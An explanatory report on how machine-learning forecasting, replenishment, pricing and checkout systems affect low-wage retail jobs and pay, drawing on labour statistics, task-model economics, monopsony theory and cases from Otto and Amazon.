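# Machine learning in retail and its effect on low-wage jobs and pay

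## What retail work can machine learning do, and who does that work now?

Machine learning is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In retail, the data are mostly records of sales and customers. Shops and online sellers use the software to forecast demand, order stock, recommend products, answer customers, set prices, run checkouts and plan shifts. People used to do all of this work, and in many shops they still do, often for low pay. In May 2025, the median American cashier earned $15.81 an hour, compared with $24.51 for the median worker in all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

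Most of these tasks are demand-side work, meaning retail work that predicts, shapes or serves customer demand. This includes forecasting, recommending, pricing, promoting, selling and taking payment, but not manufacturing, trucking or most warehouse work. The boundary is sometimes unclear. For example, shelf stockers handle goods, but the amount they handle depends on orders based on sales forecasts.

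### A loaf of bread in a supermarket chain

Suppose a chain with a few hundred shops needs to estimate how many sliced white loaves each shop will sell on Saturday. This estimate is a demand forecast, a prediction of how much of a product will sell, or how many customers will come, in a given place and period. A department manager used to make it from last Saturday's sales, the weather and memory, or a planner at head office made it for a whole region. Forecasting software takes past sales from every shop, along with dates, holidays, weather and earlier promotions, finds the patterns that best fit those sales, and applies them to the coming Saturday. In this invented example, it predicts that one shop will sell 60 loaves.

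The shop then has to decide how much to order. If it expects to sell 60 loaves, wants 6 spare in case the day is busy, and will probably have 12 left from Friday, it needs 54 more. A manager or stock clerk used to count the loaves on the shelf, work this out and send the order. Automated replenishment software, which decides how much stock to order and when, does the same calculation for every product in every shop. Some chains let the software send orders directly, while others have a person approve them first.

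When bread arrives, a stocker carries it to the shelf, moves the older loaves to the front and removes the stale ones. Software has taken over more of the shelf checking than the physical work. Cameras and scanning machines can find a gap on the shelf, but in nearly all shops a person still fills it. Analysts at the bank UBS, cited in *How is AI impacting retail employment?* (2025), count inventory scanning among the repetitive tasks that automation already replaces.

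A pricing analyst or product manager at head office sets the loaf's price, and a shop worker prints a paper label and slots it into the shelf edge. The same worker may later put discount stickers on bread that is about to expire. Dynamic pricing software changes prices often in response to demand, stock or competitors' prices. Electronic shelf labels are digital price tags that the chain can change remotely, so workers don't have to walk the aisles to update them. Surveillance pricing is a separate practice in which the seller uses personal data to charge customers different prices for the same loaf.

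Marketing teams used to choose each week's discounts for all customers, and shop assistants suggested products to go with what a customer was buying. A recommender system is software that chooses which products to show a particular shopper. It can show a bread discount in the app to a customer who usually buys a loaf on Saturdays, but not to one who never does.

Cashiers scan goods and take payment at staffed tills. At self-checkouts, customers scan their own shopping while one employee watches several machines. Newer systems add cameras with software that recognises products or detects items that nobody scanned. If a product is faulty, the customer complains to a customer service worker or, increasingly, to a chatbot first.

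The last step, scheduling staff, happens before the others reach the customer. The chain also uses the data behind its bread forecast to predict how many shoppers will come. If it expects 120 people at the tills between five and six o'clock, and one cashier can serve 30 an hour, it needs four cashiers for that hour. A shop manager used to write the weekly rota from experience. Scheduling software now uses the forecast to calculate how many staff are needed each hour and then assigns shifts to named people, so an error in Saturday's forecast can change what someone earns.

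None of these steps is a whole job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Cashiers* lists scanning items and taking payment, but also handling returns and online orders for collection, answering customers' questions, checking ages for alcohol and tobacco sales, supervising self-checkout stands and doing some mopping. Its *Retail Sales Workers* profile includes recommending and demonstrating products, taking payment, stocking shelves and watching for theft. When software takes over one of these tasks, the employer still has to decide what to do with the rest of the worker's day. The European Training Foundation's *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), a review of existing research, concludes that theoretical measures often overestimate job losses because they tend to cover what is technically feasible but not whether it is economically viable or politically acceptable.

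### Older automation, machine learning and language models

Much of the technology in that supermarket doesn't use machine learning. A barcode scanner looks up a number in a list. A fixed reorder rule ("when fewer than 20 loaves remain, order 40") stays the same in a heatwave or on Christmas Eve until somebody rewrites it. Early self-checkout machines read the barcode, weighed the bag and compared the weight with a stored figure. They saved cashiers' time mainly because customers did the scanning unpaid.

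Unlike the reorder rule, a machine-learning forecast changes as the sales data change, without anyone rewriting it. That makes it useful for thousands of small, repeated decisions that each produce a number, such as a quantity, a price or a headcount. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, are also machine learning, but they learn from text and produce text. Retailers have adopted them mostly since 2023, to answer customers, write product descriptions and help office staff.

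Writers on retail jobs often use evidence about one of these technologies to support a claim about another. A study of cashiers after stores install self-checkout measures what happens when customers take over a task, so it has little bearing on a forecasting system that changes the size of a bread order. The European Training Foundation reports early signs that writing jobs on freelance platforms have declined, but this is evidence about language models, and we can learn almost nothing from it about shelf stockers.

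Some of the evidence is also old. *Women, Automation, and the Future of Work*, a report by the Institute for Women's Policy Research, repeats a 2013 estimate by Frey and Osborne that cashiers and retail salespersons each face an automation risk above 90 per cent. That estimate was a judgement about what computers might become able to do, made before most of the systems described above existed. The report also cites 2009 research by Voss-Dahm on two shops that brought in labour-saving ordering technology. One cut working hours, while the other moved its staff to displays and to attracting and satisfying customers. The research shows that employers can make opposite choices with similar tools, although the tools were those of 2009.

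### How many retailers use AI

The latest official count comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the survey period that ended on 3 May 2026, around 14 per cent of retail firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 19.8 per cent of firms in all industries. The share was 39.7 per cent in the information sector and 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance. About 17 per cent of retailers expected to be using AI within six months. TechInformed, reporting on a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives an all-industry figure of just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026.

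The retail figure of 14 per cent is the share of firms that use AI, not the share of retail work that involves it. A chain with 2,000 shops counts the same as a gift shop with one employee. Across all industries, 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with under 20 per cent of firms with four or fewer. The UBS analysts also see larger retailers adapting faster. The share of retail employees who work for a firm that uses AI is therefore probably well above 14 per cent, though the survey does not measure it.

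The figure also does not separate the technologies. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about "any business function". A shopkeeper who uses a chatbot to write an advertisement can now answer yes, while a grocer whose ordering software uses machine-learning forecasts may not think of it as AI and may answer no. The change of wording also means that results from before and after it are not directly comparable. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9 per cent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that over 20 per cent expected to use it in the first half of 2026. Some of that increase comes from the broader question, but it is hard to know how much.

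Surveys of workers can also miss machine learning that employers use to manage them. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* tracks the share of retail workers who use generative AI, which produces text or images, in their jobs. A cashier whose employer uses a forecasting system to schedule her shifts could truthfully answer that she never uses generative AI.

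### The people who do the work

American retailers employed 15.5 million people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Retail Trade*. The four occupations closest to the tasks above account for 8.3 million retail jobs, a little over half. The table gives the bureau's 2025 figures for each, within retail and across the whole economy.

| Occupation | Jobs in retail | Median hourly pay in retail | Jobs in all industries | Median hourly pay in all industries |
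|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | 3,550,380 | $17.01 | 3,897,860 | $17.03 |
| Cashiers | 2,552,720 | $15.90 | 3,089,410 | $15.81 |
| Stockers and order fillers | 1,828,300 | $17.34 | 2,833,810 | $17.95 |
| Customer service representatives | 411,850 | $17.96 | 2,595,750 | $21.53 |

Only about one in six customer service workers works for a retailer, and that group earns roughly $3.50 an hour less than the occupation's median. Research on chatbots in call centres is therefore mostly about better-paid people in other industries.

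Pay also varies little within the shop-floor jobs. The best-paid tenth of cashiers earn at least $19.43 an hour, and the best-paid tenth of retail salespeople at least $23.02. Both thresholds are below the median for all American workers, so more than nine in ten people in either job earn less than the typical worker. Neither job usually requires a formal qualification, and cashiers learn the job in a few weeks at most.

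Hourly rates make the work look better paid than it is. The official median annual wage for a cashier in retail, $33,070, assumes 2,080 paid hours a year, or full-time work all year. The average working week in retail, including managers, is 30.2 hours. Data USA's *Cashiers* puts cashiers' average earnings in 2024 at $19,553. The two pay figures come from different kinds of data and different years, but short hours and part-year work probably explain most of the gap. A store that shortens shifts because of a forecast can lower a cashier's income without changing her hourly wage.

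Women made up 70 per cent of cashiers in 2024, according to Data USA. IWPR found that they held 52 per cent of all retail jobs in 2014–16, with men more common among stock clerks and in car and computer sales. Only 39 per cent of women cashiers and 43 per cent of men cashiers worked full time in those years. These shares may have changed since, but they are far below the share for American workers as a whole, of whom only 17 per cent worked part time in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

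Cashiers are also young. In 2024 half of them were under 25 and their median age was 25.8, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey. The share under 25 was 27 per cent among retail salespersons and 24 per cent among customer service representatives in all industries. It was 22 per cent for retail as a whole and 12 per cent for the whole workforce, according to the Bureau's *Employed persons by detailed industry and age*. Still, 373,000 cashiers were 55 or older.

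### Turnover, and how jobs go without dismissals

Turnover in retail is high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 700,000 separations in July 2026, 799,000 in August and 636,000 in September, counting everyone who left an employer, whether they quit, retired or lost the job. That averages about 4.6 per cent of retail jobs a month. At that pace, a full year would bring about 8.5 million departures from 15.5 million jobs. The share of staff who leave in a year would be smaller than those figures suggest, because one checkout job may be filled several times while many other workers stay for a long time. Retailers replaced nearly all of the people who left, hiring about 690,000 in each of the three months.

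An employer with turnover like this can shrink its workforce by hiring less. A chain with 1,000 workers that lost 4.6 per cent of them a month and filled only half of the vacancies would have about 110 fewer workers after five months, without dismissing anyone. Short training makes this easier, because remaining staff can move between the till and the shelves. It works less well where staff stay for years, or where a whole department closes at once.

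The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 200,600 fewer cashier jobs nationally in 2035 than in 2025, a loss of about 20,000 a year, and names self-service checkouts and online sales as causes. It also projects 521,300 openings a year, all to replace people who move to another occupation or stop working. The yearly loss equals about 4 per cent of those openings. Actual turnover is higher, because the projection does not count openings left by cashiers who take the same job at another store.

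According to UBS analysts, Walmart is using AI and machine learning to automate its supply chain and raise sales without adding to its headcount. If that succeeds, Walmart could employ fewer people per dollar of sales without laying anyone off.

Counts of layoffs are therefore a poor guide to how retail software affects employment. Much of the loss can fall on applicants who never get hired, many of whom would be under 25 in the case of cashiers. People who keep their jobs can also lose hours. Researchers need figures on employment, hours and hiring, and even these are hard to interpret because staff turnover is so high. A shop that has 3 per cent fewer staff a year after installing new software may have needed fewer people, or it may have had trouble finding them.

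## How can automation raise or lower the number of retail jobs and their pay?

Economists usually approach this question with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed in a series of papers since 2018. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) still treats the model as the natural starting point, but warns that a machine's productivity alone is not enough to predict its net effect on employment and wages. That effect also depends on what the machine replaces, how much money it saves and how customers respond to price changes.

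### The task model

In the model, a business makes its product by completing many tasks. A supermarket, for example, has to forecast demand, order stock, fill shelves and take payment. Either people or machines can do each task, and the business chooses whichever is cheaper for the same output. If an hour of a cashier's work costs $16, the store will buy a machine that does the same work for $12 but not one that does it for $17.

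In this model, automation means a machine takes over a task that people used to do. This has two opposite effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand from losing the task. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when lower costs or better service increase sales, because the business then needs more of the tasks that people still do.

New tasks also raise demand for labour. Online grocery shopping, for example, created the job of picking other people's orders in the aisles. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, distinguish new tasks from tools that make workers faster at existing tasks. In their model, new tasks raise pay, while faster tools can lower it. A handheld scanner that lets a stock clerk count shelves twice as fast removes no task, but a shop that needs only one count a day then needs half as many hours of counting.

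Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so technology" when it displaces workers but raises productivity little. The machine is just cheap enough to replace the worker, so the business gains little. According to *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), savings are large when the machine is very productive and the skills it replaces are scarce. Cashiers need little training and earn low pay, so replacing them with a machine saves less than replacing a specialist. So-so technology is therefore likely in retail.

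### A worked example

Suppose a supermarket chain has sales of $1 billion a year and uses 6 million hours of labour at $20 an hour. Its wage bill is $120 million, or 12 per cent of sales. A new machine cuts the hours by 10 per cent, which saves $12 million a year in wages. The machine costs $8.4 million a year, or 7 per cent of the old wage bill. The chain therefore saves $3.6 million overall, or 0.36 per cent of sales.

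Pass-through is the share of a change in costs that reaches customers as a change in price. With full pass-through, the chain cuts its prices by 0.36 per cent. The effect on sales depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales volume rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, volume rises by about 0.7 per cent.

As the chain sells more, the remaining work grows, which restores about 39,000 of the 600,000 hours that the machine removed. Total hours still fall by about 9.4 per cent. To keep hours constant, the chain would have to sell 11 per cent more. That would take a price cut of about 5 per cent, which is about 14 times the cut that the machine's savings would pay for.

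For small changes, there is a simple condition. Hours fall when

elasticity of demand × labour's share of sales × share of the replaced wages that the chain saves < 1.

In the example this is 2 × 0.12 × 0.3, or 0.072, far below 1. Even a machine that cost nothing would raise it only to 0.24. Most of what customers pay a supermarket covers the goods, so cheaper shop labour cannot reduce prices by much. With labour at 12 per cent of sales, the elasticity would have to be above 8 to keep hours from falling, even if the machine were free.

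Restrepo's own formula gives a slightly larger fall in hours, because it accounts for businesses using a task more once a machine has made it cheaper. A shop with self-checkouts, for instance, may open fewer staffed tills. The formula subtracts a measure of this substitution from the elasticity of demand. If that measure were 0.5, hours in the example would fall by about 9.5 per cent instead of 9.4.

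If the chain keeps the saving as profit, prices and volume stay the same and hours fall by the full 10 per cent. If it spends the saving on service, much as one of Voss-Dahm's two shops did, the outcome depends on whether better service attracts enough sales to pay for the hours.

The example also shows why sales per worker is a poor measure of how much a machine raises productivity. The chain's revenue rises by about 0.4 per cent while its hours fall by 9.4 per cent, so revenue per hour rises by almost 11 per cent. But its total costs per item fall by only 0.36 per cent. Restrepo makes the same objection to studies that use sales per worker to measure productivity. Labour's share of the chain's sales falls from 12 per cent to about 10.8 per cent.

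### A forecast that removes no tasks

Now suppose the chain keeps its staff's tasks the same but replaces its old forecasting software with a better version. Shelves are empty less often, and sales rise by 5 per cent at the same prices. If work grows in proportion to sales, the chain needs 300,000 more hours of work. The real increase would probably be smaller, since a till needs one cashier whether 20 or 21 customers come in an hour.

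This is a productivity effect without displacement. Acemoglu and colleagues use almost the same case, a powerful new system that replaces older inventory methods, to illustrate technology that improves work machines already do. In their model, such technology always raises real wages and has only a minor effect on labour's share of income.

The same software can have a different effect in another shop. If a department manager used to make the forecast, buying the software automates part of her job. If it raises sales by 5 per cent but cuts the hours needed per unit of sales by 10 per cent, total hours fall by 5.5 per cent. A study of "AI forecasting" will mix these cases together unless it records who or what made the forecasts before.

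### Jobs gained at one chain and lost at another

A supermarket that cuts its prices can win customers from the one across the road. If both cut prices, neither has an advantage, and total sales rise only if people buy more groceries. One firm's elasticity of demand is therefore higher than its industry's. Restrepo assumes that the elasticity is above 1 for a firm, while for an industry it can be below 1.

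If the elasticity for all groceries is 0.5 and every chain installs the machine from the worked example, volume rises by less than 0.2 per cent and hours fall by about 9.8 per cent.

The better forecast adds 300,000 hours of work at the chain. If four-fifths of the chain's extra sales come from rivals that use the same amount of labour per sale, those rivals need 240,000 fewer hours, so retail as a whole gains only 60,000. If the rivals are small shops that use more labour per sale, total hours could fall.

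Researchers often find that firms that automate grow faster than firms that don't. Restrepo argues that the task model predicts this result, and that the result reveals little about the effect on all workers. The comparison counts jobs that moved from a rival as new jobs. It can also make automation look good for employment when the adopter has only shrunk less than its competitors.

Retail employment can fall without total employment falling. When groceries get cheaper, households can spend the savings on restaurants or haircuts, and those businesses hire people. Restrepo therefore thinks economists put too much weight on the elasticity of demand when they discuss the economy as a whole. The overall effect depends instead on how large the savings are and how easily displaced workers can move to other work. The elasticity is still useful for estimating how many jobs remain in shops.

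### How displacement affects pay

The productivity effect tends to raise pay for everyone, while the displacement effect falls on the people whose tasks have been automated. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) makes this distinction between occupations, and adds that labour supply helps determine how much of the loss comes as lower wages and how much as fewer jobs. If a cashier already earns the legal minimum, her employer cannot cut her hourly rate and has to adjust hours or hiring instead.

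In the simplest version of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, workers cannot move into other groups' tasks and their total hours are fixed. The percentage change in a group's wage is the growth in the economy's output minus the share of the group's tasks that machines have taken, all divided by a measure of how readily businesses can substitute one task for another. They prefer a value of 0.5 for that measure. If a group loses 2 per cent of its tasks and output grows by 0.5 per cent, its wage falls by 3 per cent. The wage falls by more than the share of tasks lost because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, where businesses have limited use for extra labour.

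Workers can change jobs, which spreads the loss. A former cashier may apply to a warehouse or a fast-food restaurant, and the added competition for jobs holds down pay there. Restrepo finds that automation lowers a group's real wage only if its members cannot easily move to other jobs and the savings from automation are small. Cashiers' short training probably helps them move between low-paid jobs, but not into well-paid ones. If so, their wages could keep pace with those of fast-food workers while both groups earn less than they would have without the machines, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the loss.

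Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effects of lost and new tasks between 1980 and 2016 for 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the United States. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours per person by 8.2 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. These figures cover the whole economy and mostly older technology such as robots and office software. They also compare groups with one another, so they leave out any gain that all workers shared.

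Acemoglu and colleagues estimate larger effects than their model predicts. With the parameter values they adopt, a 1 per cent fall in demand for a group's labour should reduce its wage by at most 1 per cent and its employment by at most 0.5 per cent, but they estimate falls of about 1.25 per cent in wages and 1.4 per cent in hours. They suspect the gap arises because the model assumes perfectly competitive labour markets, in which workers can always find another employer who will pay the same.

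The model also includes little detail about which of a worker's tasks the machine takes over. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that pay can rise when software removes the easy tasks and leaves the ones that require expertise.

### Work passed to customers

The basic task model includes workers and machines but not customers, so it leaves out the unpaid scanning that shoppers do at self-checkouts. This scanning takes about as much labour as it does at a staffed till, and often more, because most shoppers are slower than cashiers.

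Acemoglu uses self-checkout as an example of so-so technology. In an interview republished as Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, he says such devices cut firms' costs a little, displace workers and give firms "no reason to hire more workers or pay other workers more". Some customers have noticed that they now do some of the work. A cashier quoted in Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout* described a man who rang up his own shopping, said he now worked there and demanded the staff discount.

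The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, quoted by Brookings, reasons that self-checkout probably raises productivity somewhat, because otherwise firms would keep their cashiers. But a firm's decision to buy the machines shows only that they reduce its own costs, which don't include the customer's time.

Whether self-checkout makes people better off can depend on the length of the queue. Suppose a cashier takes two minutes to ring up a basket, which costs the store 53 cents in wages, while self-checkout costs it 30 cents. The store saves 23 cents. If the customer spends two minutes longer at the machine than she would have at the till, and values her time at $10 an hour, she loses 33 cents, so self-checkout costs the store and customer together 10 cents more. If self-checkout also shortens her wait by two minutes, she loses no time and the 23 cents is a net saving.

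Customers who find a store's automated machines slow or annoying may shop elsewhere, even if prices have fallen a little. The productivity effect could then be negative, and the store would need fewer hours of work both because it had automated a task and because it was selling less. Shorter queues would tend to raise sales and the hours needed.

### Monopsony power

The basic task model also assumes that employers compete for workers until pay matches what the last worker hired adds to revenue. Many employers face less competition than that. When workers have few other good options, an employer can pay them less than they add to revenue. This ability is called monopsony power, a term the economist Joan Robinson introduced in the early 1930s. Equitable Growth's *A primer on monopsony power* compares its effects to those of a monopoly. An employer with monopsony power lowers wages and hires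 fewer people, much as a monopolist raises prices and sells less.

Suppose a shop employs ten people at $16 an hour. To attract an eleventh, it would have to offer $16.50 and raise the other ten to the same wage. The new worker would cost $16.50 plus ten raises of 50 cents, or $21.50 an hour. If she would add $20 an hour to revenue, the shop won't hire her, even though she would work for $16.50.

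Employers' power to set wages weakens the link between productivity and pay. In the standard monopsony model, if a 1 per cent higher wage attracts 4 per cent more workers, the most profitable wage is 80 per cent of what the last worker adds to revenue. When better software raises that contribution by a dollar an hour, pay rises by 80 cents. The employer offers this raise because it wants more staff. If a machine has reduced the number of workers needed, the employer can fill its jobs without raising pay.

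Under monopsony, where employers have some power to set wages, pay can still rise with productivity. *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* reports a large body of evidence that wages partly reflect how productive and profitable a worker's own employer is. If a retailer gains from machine learning, its staff may therefore do better than staff at rival chains, while still receiving only part of what they add. In a perfectly competitive market, by contrast, a chain with excellent software would pay the same for the same work as a badly run chain.

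Monopsony power can also make automation more attractive. In the example above, hiring the eleventh worker would cost the shop $21.50 an hour, so it would buy a machine that did her job for $18 an hour, even though she was willing to do it for less. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) compares monopsony to a tax on hiring that encourages excessive automation.

The argument that employer power speeds up automation is strongest for a growing shop. A shop that replaces existing staff may save only their wages, which are low where employers have a lot of power. *Oligopsony Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption* finds that the power of nineteenth-century Illinois coal mines over skilled miners reduced the use of cutting machines. It estimates that the same power would have increased the use of machines that favoured skilled labour. By analogy, a retailer that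 can hire cashiers at very low wages might be slower to replace them. Theory alone does not settle whether employer power speeds up retail automation.

In their paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo mainly study a different departure from competition, in which some jobs pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Economists call the extra pay a rent. For example, a long-serving cashier might cost $24 an hour under a union contract when she could earn at most $17 elsewhere. Her employer saves $4 an hour by replacing her with a machine that costs $20 an hour. The economy loses $3 an hour, because it spends $20 on the machine to free a worker who then produces only $17 elsewhere.

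Using American data for 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3 per cent, but that losses of this kind cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the gain. Within the affected groups, the largest wage losses were among workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay. The paper measures rents partly by how rarely people quit, since workers tend to stay in jobs that pay unusually well. Retail has high turnover, so by that measure most shop jobs carry small rents. The mechanism is more likely to affect department managers, buyers and long-serving cashiers than new starters.

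### What to look for in the evidence

These accounts lead to different expectations about jobs, pay and prices.

| Account | Jobs and hours in retail | Pay | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation with large savings | Fall unless sales grow enough to replace the lost tasks; jobs may grow in other industries | Rises on average, though displaced workers can lose | Fall if retailers pass the savings on |
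| So-so technology | Fall by nearly the full share of hours removed | Falls for displaced workers and those who compete with them for jobs | Barely change |
| Better forecast, no tasks removed | Rise at the adopting chain, and much less across retail | Rises slightly | Little change, or a small fall if less stock goes to waste |
| New tasks for staff | Rise | Rises | Depend on whether the new work cuts costs or improves service |
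| Work passed to customers | Paid hours fall; sales may fall too if customers dislike the work | Falls or stagnates for displaced workers | May fall slightly, while customers spend more time |
| Monopsony power | Lower than under competition; effect on automation uncertain | Rises by less than workers' contribution | Depend mainly on competition for customers |

Several of these effects are hard to tell apart. If a chain's staff hours fall and its prices stay the same, it may have bought a so-so technology that saved almost nothing, or it may have saved a lot and kept the money as profit. Researchers need figures on the chain's costs or profits to know which happened, and few studies of retail jobs include them. If the chain's employment grows, researchers still need to check whether its competitors lost jobs.

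## What happens to stock workers and buyers when ordering is automated?

Stock clerks and department managers count what a shop has left and order more. Buyers at head office choose products, negotiate with suppliers and place the largest orders, and some earn six-figure salaries. Automated replenishment takes over nearly the same calculation from both groups, which is how much to order, but leaves them with very different work.

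### How the software sets an order

A shop that orders too little bread loses sales, and one that orders too much throws loaves away. The usual way to balance the two is the newsvendor rule, which takes its name from a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. If cu is the cost of being one unit short and co is the cost of having one unit too many, the shop should raise its order until

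chance of meeting all demand = cu / (cu + co).

Suppose a loaf costs the shop $1, sells for $3 and is worthless if nobody buys it that day. A missed sale costs $2 in profit and an unsold loaf costs $1, so the shop should order enough to meet all demand on two days out of three. At that point, one more loaf would have a one-in-three chance of earning $2 and a two-in-three chance of losing $1. The expected gain and the expected loss are both about 67 cents, so the shop gains nothing on average by ordering it.

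To turn this into a number of loaves, the software needs an estimate of how far off the forecast is likely to be. In the table, demand is assumed to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 loaves. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the forecast error.

| | Standard deviation of 30 | Standard deviation of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves ordered | 113 | 106 |
| Expected unsold loaves | 19.5 | 9.8 |
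| Expected missed sales | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Expected cost of mismatch | $33 | $16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the better forecast. A manager with the worse forecast who ordered 100 loaves every day would lose about $36 a day, only $3 more than if she followed the rule. Halving the forecast error saves $16 a day.

With the better forecast, stockers put out about 6 fewer loaves a day and throw away about 10 fewer, while customers buy 3 more. Handling work for fresh food can therefore fall even as sales rise, so shop work may not grow in proportion to sales.

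A tin of beans that doesn't sell today can sell tomorrow, so ordering too many costs only storage and tied-up money. If those costs are 5 cents a tin and the other figures stay the same, the rule gives a target of about 159 tins. The software subtracts the tins the shop already has and orders the difference. *Inventory control of perishables in supermarkets* (van Donselaar, van Woensel and colleagues, 2006) reports that large supermarket chains began automating their shops' orders in the decade before 2006, mainly for goods with a long shelf life. Bakery and produce managers therefore probably kept their ordering work for longer than managers of tinned goods.

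Automated ordering only works well if the stock record is right. If thieves have taken the last ten jars of coffee but the record still shows ten, the software may order nothing, and the shelf stays empty until somebody notices and corrects the record. Automated ordering can therefore make a clerk's stock counts more important, even though she no longer has to calculate the orders.

### Managers who override the software

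Many retailers let staff change the software's orders. A retailer has a reason to keep paying for people's judgement if those changes improve results, and to stop allowing the changes if they make results worse.

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, by van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), compared the orders a system advised with the orders managers placed, using data on 19,417 combinations of product and shop in five shops of one supermarket chain. Managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. They seemed to be allowing for the cost of handling goods inside the shop and the extra sales that come from fuller shelves, which the system did not account for. A manager knows, for example, that a huge Friday delivery will leave cages of stock in the aisles.

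The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, while holding stock for a similar number of days on average. So software could learn much of the managers' useful knowledge from their orders, and a chain that adopted the method would need the managers less.

Managers do not always override an ordering system because of something they know. In a field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers kept postponing orders when the system advised them to order, and rushed to order when it didn't. The paper attributes departures like these to behavioural biases. But timing alone can't show that bias is the cause, because a manager spreading out her staff's work would also order on days the system had not chosen.

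Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, measured what overrides do to profit. They worked with an American retailer of replacement car parts, whose software flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular shops. Its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. The decision was about which products to keep on the shelf, so it is a step away from order sizes. (Managers also override software that recommends markdowns, which is a pricing decision.)

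For 12 months, a car-parts retailer followed its buyers' overrides of the automated ordering system in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Shops that followed the overrides were 5.77 per cent less profitable. But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent. Most car parts are mature or in decline, so the buyers' losses on those outweighed their gains on new ones.

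The researchers' explanation is that the software has no sales history for a new part, while buyers can ask suppliers how it is selling elsewhere. Dealerships supply a car's parts during its warranty period, so manufacturers see demand before parts shops do. Kesavan and Kushwaha's interviews showed that buyers and suppliers share such information all the time. Buyers could choose the products while software decides which shops get them.

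The experiment measured profit, not employment, but it suggests which buyers a retailer would want to keep. This probably varies by trade. Car parts sell slowly, with stock turning over about once a year, so the software has little data on a new part for a long time. A supermarket learns how a new loaf is selling within days, so its buyers' knowledge gives them an advantage over the software for a much shorter time. In fashion, where much of the range is new each season, that advantage could last.

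### Otto's automated buying

In 2017, the German online retailer Otto was already letting software buy goods without anyone's approval. Otto sold other brands' products that it did not keep in stock, so customers either waited for a complete order or received several parcels. They returned more goods when delivery took longer than two days. An *Economist* article reprinted in BusinessMirror (2017) describes how Otto used software from Blue Yonder, a start-up in which it held a stake, to buy goods before customers ordered them. The software drew on about 3 billion past transactions and 200 variables, including website searches and the weather.

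Otto's software predicted what would sell within 30 days with 90 per cent accuracy, and the retailer let it buy around 200,000 items a month. Surplus stock fell by a fifth, and returns fell by more than 2 million items a year. Computer Weekly's *German retailer Otto invests in neural software to net future sales* reports a 40 per cent improvement in Otto's demand forecasting. If that means the forecasting error fell by 40 per cent, the reduction is close to the halving in the bread example.

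Otto dismissed nobody because of the system and hired more people. This is weaker evidence about buyers' jobs than it appears, because much of what the software did had not been done by anyone before. No buyer could have examined that many combinations of product, colour and size. In the task model's terms, Otto got a productivity effect with little displacement.

Otto has used its own forecasting system since 2019. Oncsak writes in a company article, *Knowing what will be bought tomorrow*, that the system forecasts sales of about 2.5 million article numbers for the next 450 days, and that 35 per cent of product ranges are reordered automatically. People presumably still have some part in reordering the rest.

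In February 2026 Otto announced that it would cut about 460 full-time jobs, mostly in Hamburg. Eurofound's *Otto, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2026) lists the reasons as simpler structures, less bureaucracy and €110 million a year in lower costs, and does not mention automated ordering. Ecommerce News' *Otto lays off hundreds of customer service employees* describes an earlier cut of 480 jobs in call centres. But the 2026 plan also aims to make Otto a technology-driven platform business. On a platform, outside sellers decide what to stock, so the company needs fewer buyers however good its forecasts are.

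### Amazon takes its buyers' hands off the wheel

Amazon automated work done by its buyers, called vendor managers, who worked out how much of a brand's product each warehouse needed, negotiated the price and placed the order. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, traces the change to 2012, when senior managers began to ask whether people needed to do this work.

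Amazon had 20 million products, but textbook machine-learning methods worked for perhaps 1,000 that sold in large volumes and failed on those that sold only occasionally. Its scientists tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with the staff's. At first, vendor managers saw the predictions and made their own decisions. In 2015 the programme took the name "Hands off the Wheel", and management set targets for the share of decisions that should involve no person. Some manual changes now needed a senior manager's approval.

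This made it harder to use the kind of knowledge that had helped the car-parts buyers. Vendor managers used to be able to raise an order when they heard that a brand was planning a big advertising campaign. *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, says that staff later had to justify such increases and became reluctant to make them. Software also took over some negotiation. To take part in a brief sale, a supplier entered its offer in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon would accept it and how many units to buy.

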